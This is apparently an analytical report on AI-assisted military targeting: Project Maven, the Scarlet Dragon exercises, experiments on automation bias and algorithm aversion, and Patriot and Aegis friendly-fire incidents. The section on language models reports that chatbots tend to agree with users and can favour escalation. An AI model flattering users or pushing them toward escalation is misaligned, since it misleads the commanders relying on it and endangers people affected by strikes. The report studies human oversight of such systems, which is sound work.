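The commander can still stop the strike but may not see what the analyst saw, because Maven changes its interface and restricts data according to each user's role and clearance. The public demonstrations mostly show an operator selecting targets and weapons, so it is unclear how much evidence comes with a request for approval.

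Targets planned well in advance go through further checks. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes a target list that Central Command has built over decades and that military lawyers scrutinise. Reviewers check targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. These checks work only if corrections reach the list. Before the Iran school strike, The Decoder reports, an analyst had recorded the building's change of use in a tool that wasn't linked to the official target database.

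### Scarlet Dragon

The 18th Airborne Corps, which the US Army keeps ready to deploy at short notice, developed this workflow in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, starting in December 2020. Soldiers practised everything from finding a target to firing at it, first in simulations and eventually with live rounds against practice targets.

Each round of development lasted about 90 days. The corps set goals, companies changed the software, and soldiers tried the new version in an exercise. Company engineers worked next to the soldiers, taught them to use the system and noted what frustrated them. At least 21 companies took part, and the corps sometimes gave two of them the same task to compare their approaches. A separate contractor ran continuous tests. Because the exercises came so often, officers could revise the unit's procedures along with the software.

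Probasco gives two examples of how soldiers responded when the software got worse. In one, soldiers using an algorithm noticed that it performed worse as the weather changed. It still worked, but they went to the developers, who improved it for a range of weather conditions. In the other, operators switched off algorithms when they saw accuracy fall.

Both responses depended on experienced users who could tell that something was wrong. Even they could overlook misses, because an algorithm that stops reporting launchers in fog might seem to be working well.

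The exercises also made the system much faster. According to MeriTalk (2024), Brigadier General John Cogbill, the corps's deputy commander, said a "digital target pass" took 743 minutes in the first exercise and less than one minute by August 2024. Passing a target means sending it to the unit that will fire. A minute is too short for careful identification, a legal review and an estimate of civilian harm, so the staff must either do that work outside the measured time or do very little of it. The figure is therefore better evidence of how quickly data moves than of how quickly people make sound decisions.

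Cogbill said there must always be a human in the loop, but described that person as an "override if the AI starts to stray", which is closer to a human on the loop. The published workflow, however, requires a person to confirm the label and approve the strike. If staff see themselves as an override, they may approve by default and look closely only when something seems odd.

### Twenty people and two thousand

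The best-known claim about Maven, from Probasco's study, is that the corps, using the system, matched the performance of the US military's time-critical targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a cell many people consider the most efficient in American history. The corps's cell had about 20 people, while the Iraq cell "benefitted from" more than 2,000 staff.

The study doesn't define "performance". It could mean the number of targets processed in a day, the time from detection to strike, or the share of strikes that hit the right target. The study gives no figures for any of these. It probably means speed and volume, because General Michael Kurilla, who commanded the corps when the exercises began, judged the project by the efficiency of its targeting, and army leaders hoped to reach 1,000 decisions an hour. Even if 20 people shared those decisions and only one person looked at each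 target, each person would have 72 seconds per target.

The two headcounts may not cover the same kinds of work either. The 20 people were members of the corps's cell, but the 2,000 seem to include staff who supported the Iraq cell from outside. An equivalent count for the corps would add the engineers, the people who labelled training images and the agencies that supplied the satellite data. The corps was also attacking practice targets in an exercise, while the Iraq cell was looking for real forces that were trying to hide. Communications and satellites also improved in the 20 years between the two operations, so Maven can't explain the whole difference in staffing.

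The comparison is still good evidence that a small team with this software can handle targets at a pace that once needed a far larger organisation, but it isn't evidence that the small team makes as few mistakes. People have also exaggerated the claim when repeating it. The introduction to Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* describes Maven as "shrinking missile-targeting teams from 2,000 to 20", which wrongly suggests that the army replaced 99% of one team with software.

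Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, made a bigger claim in October 2026. He said that planning 1,000 strikes for one day used to take 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Assuming 40-hour weeks, that cuts the planning time per strike from four working hours to about 14 seconds. Nobody can examine a target's identity in 14 seconds, so the planner has to rely on checks that other people have already made. Sankar has a commercial interest in the comparison.

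Officials and vendors have published much less about errors than about speed and staffing. The main public accuracy figures still come from a 2024 Bloomberg report. According to Military Times, the software was 60% accurate overall but less than 30% accurate in conditions such as bad weather. Neither figure measures the error rate of the whole workflow, which would be the share of approved targets that turned out to be wrong. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", which may be true, but the evidence it presents is about time and staff numbers.

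### What language models added

In November 2024 Palantir announced that it would bring Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, to classified networks. Maven's users could then ask questions in ordinary English. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that language models can take in thousands of detections and find patterns over time. They can also help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action.

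According to CSIS, Maven Threads works with documents that the user uploads, Agent Studio gives assistants access to an organisation's own information and tools, and Maven Logic lets staff build language-model functions without writing code. In a 2023 Palantir demonstration, which showed planned features, an analyst asks about battlefield conditions, receives proposed courses of action and carries one forward in the same window. An anonymous official at the agency told Manson that language models had made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision.

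The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude worked with Maven to identify points of interest but did not create targets directly. A person still had to turn a point of interest into a target, though the software had already narrowed the choice.

A mistake in a written summary is harder to see than a wrong label on an image, because the analyst sees only a clear sentence. For example, the model might report, from 400 detections, that launchers gather near the barn every night. Some of the detections may be lorries, and the model may have left out the nights when nothing came or made up a visit. The pattern could even come from the drone's schedule, because the vehicles will seem to come only at night if the drone flies over only then.

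According to Manson, Pentagon staff know that models tend to agree with the user, that they can become less accurate over time, and that research has found chatbots can favour escalation. An officer who asks whether a strike is sensible may therefore get a more aggressive answer than a careful colleague would give.

Some staff have tried to deal with this by adding guardrails to the prompt, such as an instruction to check that the advice won't escalate the conflict. Manson heard that this works rather well, but thinks it needs continual testing. The model is also checking its own advice, so the user gets no independent evidence.

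Public accounts describe how an analyst confirms or rejects a yellow box, but not how a user would check a summary or a draft plan. The obvious method is to go back to the detections. Opening 20 of the 400 at random would take 15 minutes at 45 seconds each. If a tenth of all the detections were wrong, the sample would have about an 88% chance of including at least one of them. The analyst would also have to look for nights that the summary left out. Staff who use a summary because they have no time to look at detections are unlikely to do any of this.

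### More users and different models

The Pentagon removed Claude from Maven after a contract dispute with Anthropic. By September 2026, the Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, had said that the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago". According to Sankar in October, people who build AI applications for the department can now pick from several suppliers' models. These include Google's, OpenAI's and xAI's, as well as open-weight ones like Nemotron, which Nvidia makes.

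With several models, the Pentagon no longer depends on one company, as it did with Anthropic, a dependence Michael considers a mistake. But it also has more to test, because a guardrail prompt that restrained Claude may not restrain Grok, xAI's model, and a unit that knew Claude's weak spots has to learn new ones. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), Michael said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than both. A commander cannot infer from users' preferences or a model's speed which model invents fewer facts. Users could put the same question to two models and look more closely when the answers differ, though the answers could agree and still be wrong if both models read the same wrong detections.

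The number of Maven users has grown quickly. A May 2024 contract was meant to extend the system to thousands of users at five major US commands, according to *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024). *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. The Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands in October, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026).

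In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the department to make Maven a programme of record by the end of September. A programme of record is a formally approved programme in the Pentagon's budget, so the status signals a long-term commitment. NATO acquired its own version of Maven in spring 2025. *Poland Purchases Palantir's Maven Software* (Weeks, 2026) reports that Poland signed a five-year contract worth about $300 million on 27 November 2026.

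The Pentagon's AI chief says Maven has also replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). Staff used to move detections between systems by hand, which was slow and introduced mistakes. But each transfer also put the detection in front of another person, who might have noticed an error, such as a lorry identified as a launcher. With a single system, a force has to deliberately assign someone to make that second check.

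The Scarlet Dragon method is hard to reproduce for 100,000 people. The soldiers in Scarlet Dragon used the software repeatedly, knew when it was getting worse and had an engineer beside them. Someone who received an account last month is less likely to notice that a detector has begun to fail in fog. If one unit switches that detector off, the others need to hear about it the same day, or they will go on accepting its yellow boxes.

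## Trusting the machine too much or too little

When Maven labels a vehicle a launcher, the analyst can make two opposite mistakes. One is automation bias, where the analyst accepts the label because the software supplied it, even though the vehicle is a lorry. The other is algorithm aversion, where the analyst rejects a correct label because they distrust software. Forces tend to worry more about automation bias, but an analyst who routinely ignores a good tool will also make avoidable mistakes.

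### Two opposite errors

Automation bias includes errors of commission, in which a person follows the machine's wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. For example, an analyst might half notice a long tube under a tarpaulin but move on because the software has drawn no box around it.

One common explanation for why people defer to a machine is that accepting a ready answer saves effort. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, describes another, called moral buffering. People may feel less guilt about a bad outcome if a machine recommended the decision, which gives them a reason to defer to it.

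Algorithm aversion can be as dangerous as trusting the software too much, even when it looks like caution. If the software correctly labels a vehicle as a lorry and the analyst overrules it, the force may strike the lorry. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, whose crew rejected their combat system's correct identification of an Iranian airliner in 1988 and shot the airliner down.

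Accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice are both errors, and reducing one can increase the other. Suppose the software disagrees with an analyst's first answer in 100 cases and is right in 60 of them. The analyst switches to the software's answer in 80% of the cases where it is right and 50% of the cases where it is wrong. The analyst therefore rejects right advice 12 times and accepts wrong advice 20 times. The unit then warns its analysts to be more sceptical, and both switching rates fall by 30 percentage points. The analyst now accepts wrong advice only 8 times but rejects right advice 30 times, so total errors rise from 32 to 38.

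A force might still prefer the 38 errors if accepting wrong advice leads to strikes on civilians. But the warning only made the analyst less willing to switch. To reduce both kinds of error, the analyst has to get better at telling right advice from wrong, which usually takes better evidence or more skill.

### The West Point experiment

In May 2025, Kahn and her co-authors tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the results with those of 702 civilians who had taken the same test in an earlier survey in nine countries. All the civilians had attended university and were 25 or younger, to match the cadets.

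Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They first did five practice rounds with no time limit and were told after each whether they were right. They then did ten test rounds, five easier and five harder, with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds and parts of the aircraft hidden.

In each test round, participants gave a first answer and then usually received advice. The advice came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and the researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. They also decided at random whether the advice was right. Participants could then keep their answer or change it. In about one round in nine they got no advice and couldn't change their answer.

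The researchers measured the two errors using only the easier rounds with AI advice. In the harder rounds, a key feature was completely hidden, so nobody could check the advice by looking.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Rejected right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Adjusted chance of following wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
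| Practice rounds answered correctly | 77% | 52% |

The adjusted rates are about twice the raw ones because they cover only the rounds in which the AI was wrong. The raw 3.9% appears to be the cadets' 20 switches to wrong advice as a share of all 516 easier rounds with AI advice, including the half or so in which the advice was right. If about 258 of those rounds had wrong advice, the rate is about 8%. The adjusted figures also account for differences in age, sex, practice score, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI.

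On either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians did, but the two groups rejected right advice about equally often. Kahn and colleagues conclude that whatever protected the cadets from bad advice didn't make them more willing to accept good advice, and that trusting the machine too much and trusting it too little may need separate remedies.

The counts make the second half of that conclusion doubtful. If about 258 of the cadets' rounds had correct advice, 229 rejections would mean they rejected it almost nine times in ten. More likely, the 229 include many rounds in which the cadet's first answer was already right and needed no change. The researchers acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer.

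If the cadets' first answers in these rounds were right 77% of the time, as in practice, about 59 of the 258 rounds would have begun with a wrong answer. The cadets would have switched to the right answer in about 29 of those, or half. The same calculation for the civilians gives about one in five. On these assumptions, the cadets were better than the civilians at accepting right advice as well as rejecting wrong advice. The true figures could be quite different, because the test rounds had a time limit and the practice rounds didn't.

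The 8.3% also understates how often wrong advice went uncorrected. If a cadet's first answer was wrong and the AI then gave the same wrong answer, the cadet had no reason to switch, and the round didn't count as automation bias even though the final answer was wrong.

Another difficulty is that the civilians scored 52% in practice, about what guessing between two answers would produce, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The adjustment for practice scores should remove some of this difference, but five rounds are a rough measure of skill.

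There are other reasons not to apply the figures directly to a targeting cell. The cadets were students, not serving analysts, and fewer than half of those invited completed the test. The civilians took it in 2022, before chatbots became common and three years before the cadets did. Half the advice was wrong, a far higher error rate than most forces would knowingly accept in a tool. The test also didn't measure errors of omission, because participants never had a chance to act without an alert.

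Kahn and colleagues think the academy's training may explain the cadets' results, but say they can't prove it. The cadets knew more about AI than the civilians, yet in the adjusted analysis knowledge of AI didn't predict who followed wrong advice. To find out whether training helps, researchers would have to train some cadets and not others, then test both groups.

### People who know a little about AI

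The civilians came from a survey of about 9,000 adults. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) used it to study how knowledge of AI affects reliance on it. Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's background in AI by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. They expected people with no background to be wary, people with a little to be overconfident, and people with a lot to know when to question the software.

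The results roughly fit this pattern. People with the lowest scores had a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 25% for people with somewhat higher scores and fell to 16% for those with the highest. Participants also changed their answers more often in the harder rounds, which suggests that people rely more on advice when they can't judge for themselves.

These figures measure reliance, not automation bias, because they include switches to right answers as well as wrong ones. There were also few people at the high end of the knowledge scale, since only 25 answered both quiz questions on AI completely correctly.

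The pattern matters for a system like Maven, which now has more than 100,000 users, many of whom probably know a little about AI. If the survey's explanation is right, a short introductory course could make a wary user overconfident. But the survey compared different people at one time and didn't follow anyone through a course, so it can't show that this happens.

### Experiments with soldiers and officers

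More recent experiments with military participants have mostly found too little reliance on AI, or none. The largest study is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. They built a replica of a real decision-support system for targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage.

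*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. More detailed information removed the difference. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limits.

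A preference for human sources doesn't show how well people catch a machine's mistakes. Someone can trust software less than an intelligence officer and still approve a bad recommendation from either. Early press reports from Gaza described operators approving targets within seconds. An experiment without a wartime workload can't show how people behave under that pressure.

In Australia, Dobos and his co-authors tested whether labels on a video affect decisions to shoot. In August and September 2024, 81 trainee officers each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds and controlled a crosshair with a mouse. They played a gunner protecting colleagues from 500 metres away, with orders to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. In half the scenarios, someone came out of a cabin carrying a rifle or a camera. In the others, someone carrying a gun or a phone walked past a colleague. Some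 clips had correct AI-style labels, some had wrong ones and some had none.

The labels made no statistically significant difference, whether right or wrong, even though the participants made mistakes that a correct label could have prevented. In the clearer versions of the cabin clips, the published coefficients imply that they made the right decision about 93% of the time when the person had a rifle but held fire only about 29% of the time when the person had a camera.

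The experiment had only 81 participants, so it could have missed a modest effect. The researchers had also told participants that the labels might be wrong, and Dobos and colleagues suggest that some may have ignored the labels for that reason. In the full report, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) limit the conclusion to fairly simple situations in which people feel confident about what they see.

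That limit excludes much of the targeting cycle. A commander looking at a ranked list, or an officer who has only a record with a location and a description, can't judge the target by eye. Shi and colleagues' experiment on overseeing AI may be a better guide to those jobs. After people in it saw the AI's suggestions, they did worse on the cases the AI got wrong.

Senior officers express more favourable attitudes to AI, with conditions. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI technology in a fictional war and rated their trust in it. The descriptions varied features such as the AI's purpose, its precision and how much control people kept. Officers trusted the AI more when it collected intelligence than when it carried out strikes. They also trusted it more when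 humans kept some control and when its use was internationally regulated. Describing the AI as having the highest precision instead of moderate precision raised trust by 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The survey measured what officers said about hypothetical systems, so it doesn't show how they would treat a real system's recommendations. Officers can reasonably trust a more precise tool more, but they may then check it too little to catch its remaining mistakes.

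### When the tool is nearly always right

Lyell and Coiera reported in a 2016 review, cited by Kahn and colleagues, that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was consistently highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. This fits Pfaff's point that an AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable if its reviewers are inattentive.

Taken literally, that claim requires a very large drop in attention. Suppose a tool makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 reports and a reviewer catches 90, so 10 get through. If a better version makes only 10 mistakes and the reviewer stops checking altogether, 10 still get through. In this example, the better tool can lead to more uncaught mistakes only if the reviewer used to catch more than 90 of the 100. A reviewer who caught 95 missed 5, and would now have to miss more than 5 of the 10 to do worse.

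The danger is greater when a reliable tool is used in conditions where it often fails. Suppose the force moves into forest, where 600 of the tool's next 1,000 reports are wrong. A reviewer who still catches 90% of mistakes misses 60. If months of nearly perfect reports have lowered the reviewer's catch rate to 20%, 480 get through. The reviewer's habits suit the old conditions, and the reviewer may take some time to notice that anything has changed.

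Frequent errors don't always keep people alert either. In a March 2026 opinion article for Military Times, Mikey Dickerson, the founding administrator of the U.S. Digital Service, described the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine introduced in 1982. It often stopped with an unclear error message, and the operator had to press a key to proceed. Some operators did this dozens or hundreds of times a day, usually without harm, so they also did it when the fault was real. Six patients received overdoses and three died. Analysts could develop the same habit if a target detector constantly raises trivial alarms.

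Reviewers may also lose skills they no longer use. An analyst who spends a year confirming the detector's yellow boxes gets little practice at searching an image unaided, but needs that skill when snow makes the detector unusable or jamming cuts off access to it. Dobos and colleagues describe a related worry, which ethicists call moral deskilling. People who regularly leave hard choices to software may become worse at making them.

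The evidence for skill loss among military analysts is thin. One of the studies Pfaff cites was of people writing essays with an AI assistant, which is very different from searching satellite images. Pfaff also notes research suggesting that people's ability to concentrate hasn't declined, although switching rapidly between tasks can hurt performance. Forces could measure skill loss by testing analysts without the tool when they join a unit and again a year later.

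### Which remedies have evidence behind them

There is good reason to have people answer before they see the advice. Every participant in the cadet experiment did this in every round, so the experiment doesn't show how much the order helped. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective design measures make people engage critically with the software's output and check it independently.

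Explanations have a more mixed record. In the Israeli experiments, they reduced aversion and, according to the abstract, led people to evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully. But Romeo and Conti's review found that explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding, especially among people who know little about AI. A force should check whether any extra approvals were correct before counting them as an improvement.

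An explanation is more useful if it gives the analyst something to check. If the explanation is "The vehicle has a long tube and four axles," the analyst can look for the tube and count the axles. An explanation such as "The model is confident because the object matches known launchers" gives the analyst nothing to check because it only repeats the answer.

What the cadets were told about the adviser's testing affected how much they relied on it. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when told it had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when told it was still being tested. The matched civilians showed almost no difference. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that the cadets' trust was better calibrated.

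But the "tested" adviser in the experiment was no more accurate than the other, because the researchers chose right and wrong advice at random. The cadets responded to a claim about testing that was unrelated to the advice they received. A system card that gives only average accuracy could mislead analysts in the same way.

General warnings are a weaker remedy. The Australian trainees knew that the labels could be wrong, and they seem to have disregarded right and wrong ones alike. The experiment had no group without the warning, so it can't show that the warning was the cause. With a specific warning, such as "often mistakes fuel lorries for launchers in forest", analysts would at least know which reports to examine and could still use the others.

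A unit can also plant known errors among the reports and see whether analysts catch them. The military experiments described above didn't test this, but Lyell and Coiera's finding gives it some indirect support, because planted errors make the tool seem less consistently accurate. Planted errors also let the unit estimate what share of errors its analysts catch. If staff plant five a day for 20 days and analysts catch 70 of the 100, the true catch rate is probably between about 60% and 80%. At two minutes per error, this takes ten minutes a day.

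The planted errors have to resemble the tool's real mistakes, so old false alarms from the unit's log would be better than obviously wrong pictures. Staff should also include images of known launchers with the yellow box removed, to test for errors of omission. They must have a reliable procedure for removing every planted report before it can reach a target list.

Rotating analysts between tasks is sensible and takes few resources, but the evidence for it in this setting is weak. The fatigue-aware referral system described earlier has been shown to work only with simulated reviewers. Rotation will also do little for analysts' skills if each new task is to confirm another tool's output. A better schedule would include regular periods in which analysts search images without software and staff score the results against the images' known contents.

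### A person who only approves

Dickerson argues that giving a person no job except approving a machine's actions is a design failure. The operator's attention and skill decline until they can no longer supervise the system. Dickerson thinks this can be worse than having no human oversight, because the organisation wrongly believes it still has a safeguard.

Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, agrees that putting a person in front of a machine gives a false sense of security. She points out that human intervention can even cause accidents. US Navy F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer sets the correct angle more reliably than they can. But she is more optimistic about what armed forces can do, because testing, doctrine and training give them more control than most companies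 have over how their people use equipment.

The cadet results give this reply some support. The cadets didn't simply accept what the AI told them, and they followed wrong advice much less often than the civilians did. The meaningless approval that Dickerson predicts is therefore not inevitable, at least over a test that took about 12 minutes.

However, the cadets had practised the task, could see the aircraft, and had already given their own answer when the advice arrived. A commander who receives a one-line request and 30 seconds to approve it has none of these advantages. The experiment supports giving reviewers a real part in the judgement, and Dickerson would probably agree, but it doesn't show that training can make a bare approval step safe.

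Training also can't help a reviewer choose an option that the software has already filtered out, which is the problem Annett and Giordano begin with. War on the Rocks (2026) distinguishes this from automation bias, in which a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the system recommends. The article blames institutions more than software for this, because doctrine, command climate and personnel evaluations determine whether people treat judgement as a duty or a delay. An analyst whose superiors count targets per hour has a reason to keep pressing "accept", even after good training.

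## Doctrine in practice: the Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems

Armed forces had to decide how far to trust a machine's label long before Maven. Patriot, a US Army system of radars and missile launchers, and Aegis, its counterpart on US Navy ships, have tracked aircraft and missiles since the 1980s, and both can fire without a person deciding to. Their crews have shot down friendly and civilian aircraft. Official inquiries into those accidents give far more detail than anything published about Maven, and they show how doctrine, training and settings affect whether a system's weakness kills anyone.

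Neither Patriot nor Aegis was a machine-learning system. Programmers wrote the rules that classified objects, so after an accident investigators could read the rule behind a wrong label and say how it should change. Nobody can do that with a detector that learned from examples. But crews using either kind of system are in much the same position. They get information from software and have little time to check it, and most of the objects around them are harmless.

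### How Patriot mistook aircraft for missiles

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries were deployed to shoot down ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, they had no general role against aircraft. But they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals.

Patriot's computer compared the flight path of each object on its radar with stored descriptions of hostile missiles. It also used identification friend or foe (IFF), in which the battery sends a radio signal and a friendly aircraft replies with a code. A friendly aircraft with a broken transponder doesn't reply, just like a missile. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains that programmers had based the criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles on the many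 types available worldwide, which made them very broad. A jet descending towards an airfield near the battery could fit them.

Patriot has several modes. In semi-automatic mode, the computer identifies and ranks threats, and a person orders each shot. In automatic mode, the system fires by itself unless a person stops it.

### Three incidents in 2003

Just before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. As it began its descent, the crew of a Patriot battery saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an IFF signal and got no reply. With about a minute to decide, they fired, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

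The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments didn't show. The Patriot battery also hadn't loaded the codes for a simpler type of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider air picture. The British inquiry thought that, with a better picture, the Patriot crew would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

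Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16. The pilot mistook the Patriot for an enemy battery and destroyed it with a missile, though nobody was hurt. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a study of software in military accidents, notes that pilots already feared flying near Patriots because the radars so often locked on to them.

About a week later, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. This time the computer had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. Ding explains that when several Patriot radars close together tracked the same aircraft, their pulses could create false missile tracks, known as "ghost tracks". Breaking Defense reports that the Army had already introduced safety measures meant to put people firmly in control before this shootdown.

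### What the Patriot inquiries found

Patriot did well at its main job of stopping ballistic missiles. The batteries engaged all nine that threatened the areas they defended, and the Defense Science Board judged eight of those engagements successful and the ninth probably so. If each target fired on counts as a reported threat, recall was 100% and precision was 82%, since nine of the 11 targets were ballistic missiles.

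The precision was low because friendly aircraft far outnumbered missiles. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the first 30 days, and Patriot crews shot down two aircraft, or roughly one for every 20,000 sorties. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and crews had engaged them all, the same two mistakes would have left precision at 99.8%. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* likewise notes that once the coalition controlled the air, the batteries faced few missiles and many friendly aircraft.

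The Defense Science Board criticised the Army for using a largely automatic operating procedure and training operators to trust the software. The board accepted that heavy missile attacks would require such a design, but found it poorly suited to this war.

The British inquiry reached a similar conclusion about the Tornado. Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The crew that shot it down was fully trained, but on generic threats rather than on Iraq's weapons or on spotting false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Caplin (2004), then a junior defence minister, told Parliament that the battery had followed its self-defence rules. FlightGlobal reported that US Central Command also found that the crew had acted in "perceived self-defence" and within existing procedures.

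The Army also had warnings before the war. The encrypted form of IFF had performed poorly in many exercises, and the Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had pushed through a lasting fix. Ding cites the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who found that operational tests had revealed the risk of mistaking aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. The Army did not correct the problem or teach operators about it.

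A person launched the missile at the Tornado, so a human was in the loop. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who has worked on Patriot for 35 years, argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. The Patriot crew did check for an identification friend or foe (IFF) reply before firing, but the Tornado's transponder was broken, so checking it a second time couldn't expose the error.

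The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, which would require new software, displays and training. The military later upgraded the software and changed the displays. The British inquiry's reviewing officer recommended that every aircraft test its IFF with a controller after take-off and that the Tornado's cockpit warn of every kind of IFF failure.

### Aegis and its preset rules

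Aegis offers much the same choices as Patriot, but Navy crews can switch parts of it on separately. They do this with preset rules, which the Navy calls "doctrine" or "doctrine statements". This is a narrower use of the word than elsewhere in this report, because these rules are settings in the ship's computer. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describe the main ones:

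- **Identification rules** send IFF signals to contacts in a chosen area, label contacts as friendly, unknown or hostile, or remove false ones such as weather.
- **Auto SM** picks out threats and alerts the crew, who must fire the missile themselves. (SM stands for Standard Missile.)
- **Auto-Special** fires at any threat that meets the set conditions, unless a person halts it.

A captain might allow Auto-Special only against very fast, low objects coming from one direction. The captain then makes the decision before the attack, when there is time to think, but has to foresee what else might meet the conditions. When every rule is off, the crew identifies each contact by hand from its speed, position, IFF reply and radio emissions.

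### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used, and its normal route to Dubai took it towards the ship. Seven minutes later, the Vincennes shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988) compared the ship's data recordings with the crew's accounts. Distances here are in nautical miles and times are in GMT.

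| Time | What the Aegis data contained | What the crew reported or believed |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | New contact at 47 miles, sending a civilian IFF code | Unknown, assumed enemy |
| 06:50 | 34 miles away at 6,160 feet, civilian code only | An Iranian F-14 fighter |
| 06:52 | 20 miles away at about 10,000 feet, climbing | An F-14 that was ignoring warnings |
| 06:53 | 14 to 16 miles away at 11,000 to 12,000 feet, climbing | An F-14, soon reported as descending |
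| 06:54 | 10 miles away at 12,950 feet as the first missile left | Several people later remembered 6,000 to 8,000 feet |

The F-14 label came from human error in using the IFF equipment. An operator selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, but the area from which the console read replies didn't move with the aircraft and had to be moved by hand. For almost 90 seconds the console was still reading signals from around the airport, where a military aircraft on the ground probably replied. The military code appeared only briefly, but the operator announced an F-14, and another crew member added that label to the large screen the captain was using.

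One officer called out that the contact might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain, William Rogers, raised a hand to acknowledge it. But the crew had reasons to expect a fighter. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack that weekend. In the previous month, US ships in the area had challenged 150 aircraft by radio, and only two had been airliners.

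In the final minute or so, a crew member repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending. Rogers's chief adviser on air threats had a display that would have shown it climbing, but passed on the report without checking. The adviser later said of those reporting, "I had no reason to doubt them." Rogers was busy with the gunboats and a jammed gun, and the large screen couldn't show altitude in real time.

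Nobody has fully explained the false reports. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people who expect an attack unconsciously distort the evidence to fit their expectation. The investigators also thought someone might have read out the falling range and others might have mistaken it for altitude.

*The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a Navy historian's account, gives another explanation. According to Cox, Aegis had changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131 and reused 4474 for a distant US Navy jet that was descending. When Rogers asked about 4474, he got accurate information about the jet instead of the airliner. The official timeline shows one operator briefly selecting a contact numbered 4474 that was 110 miles away. However, the investigators concluded that no such track mix-up had occurred, so the explanation remains uncertain.

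The official report concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the Aegis data. Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. General George Crist, head of Central Command, thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that one piece of information would have settled the matter.

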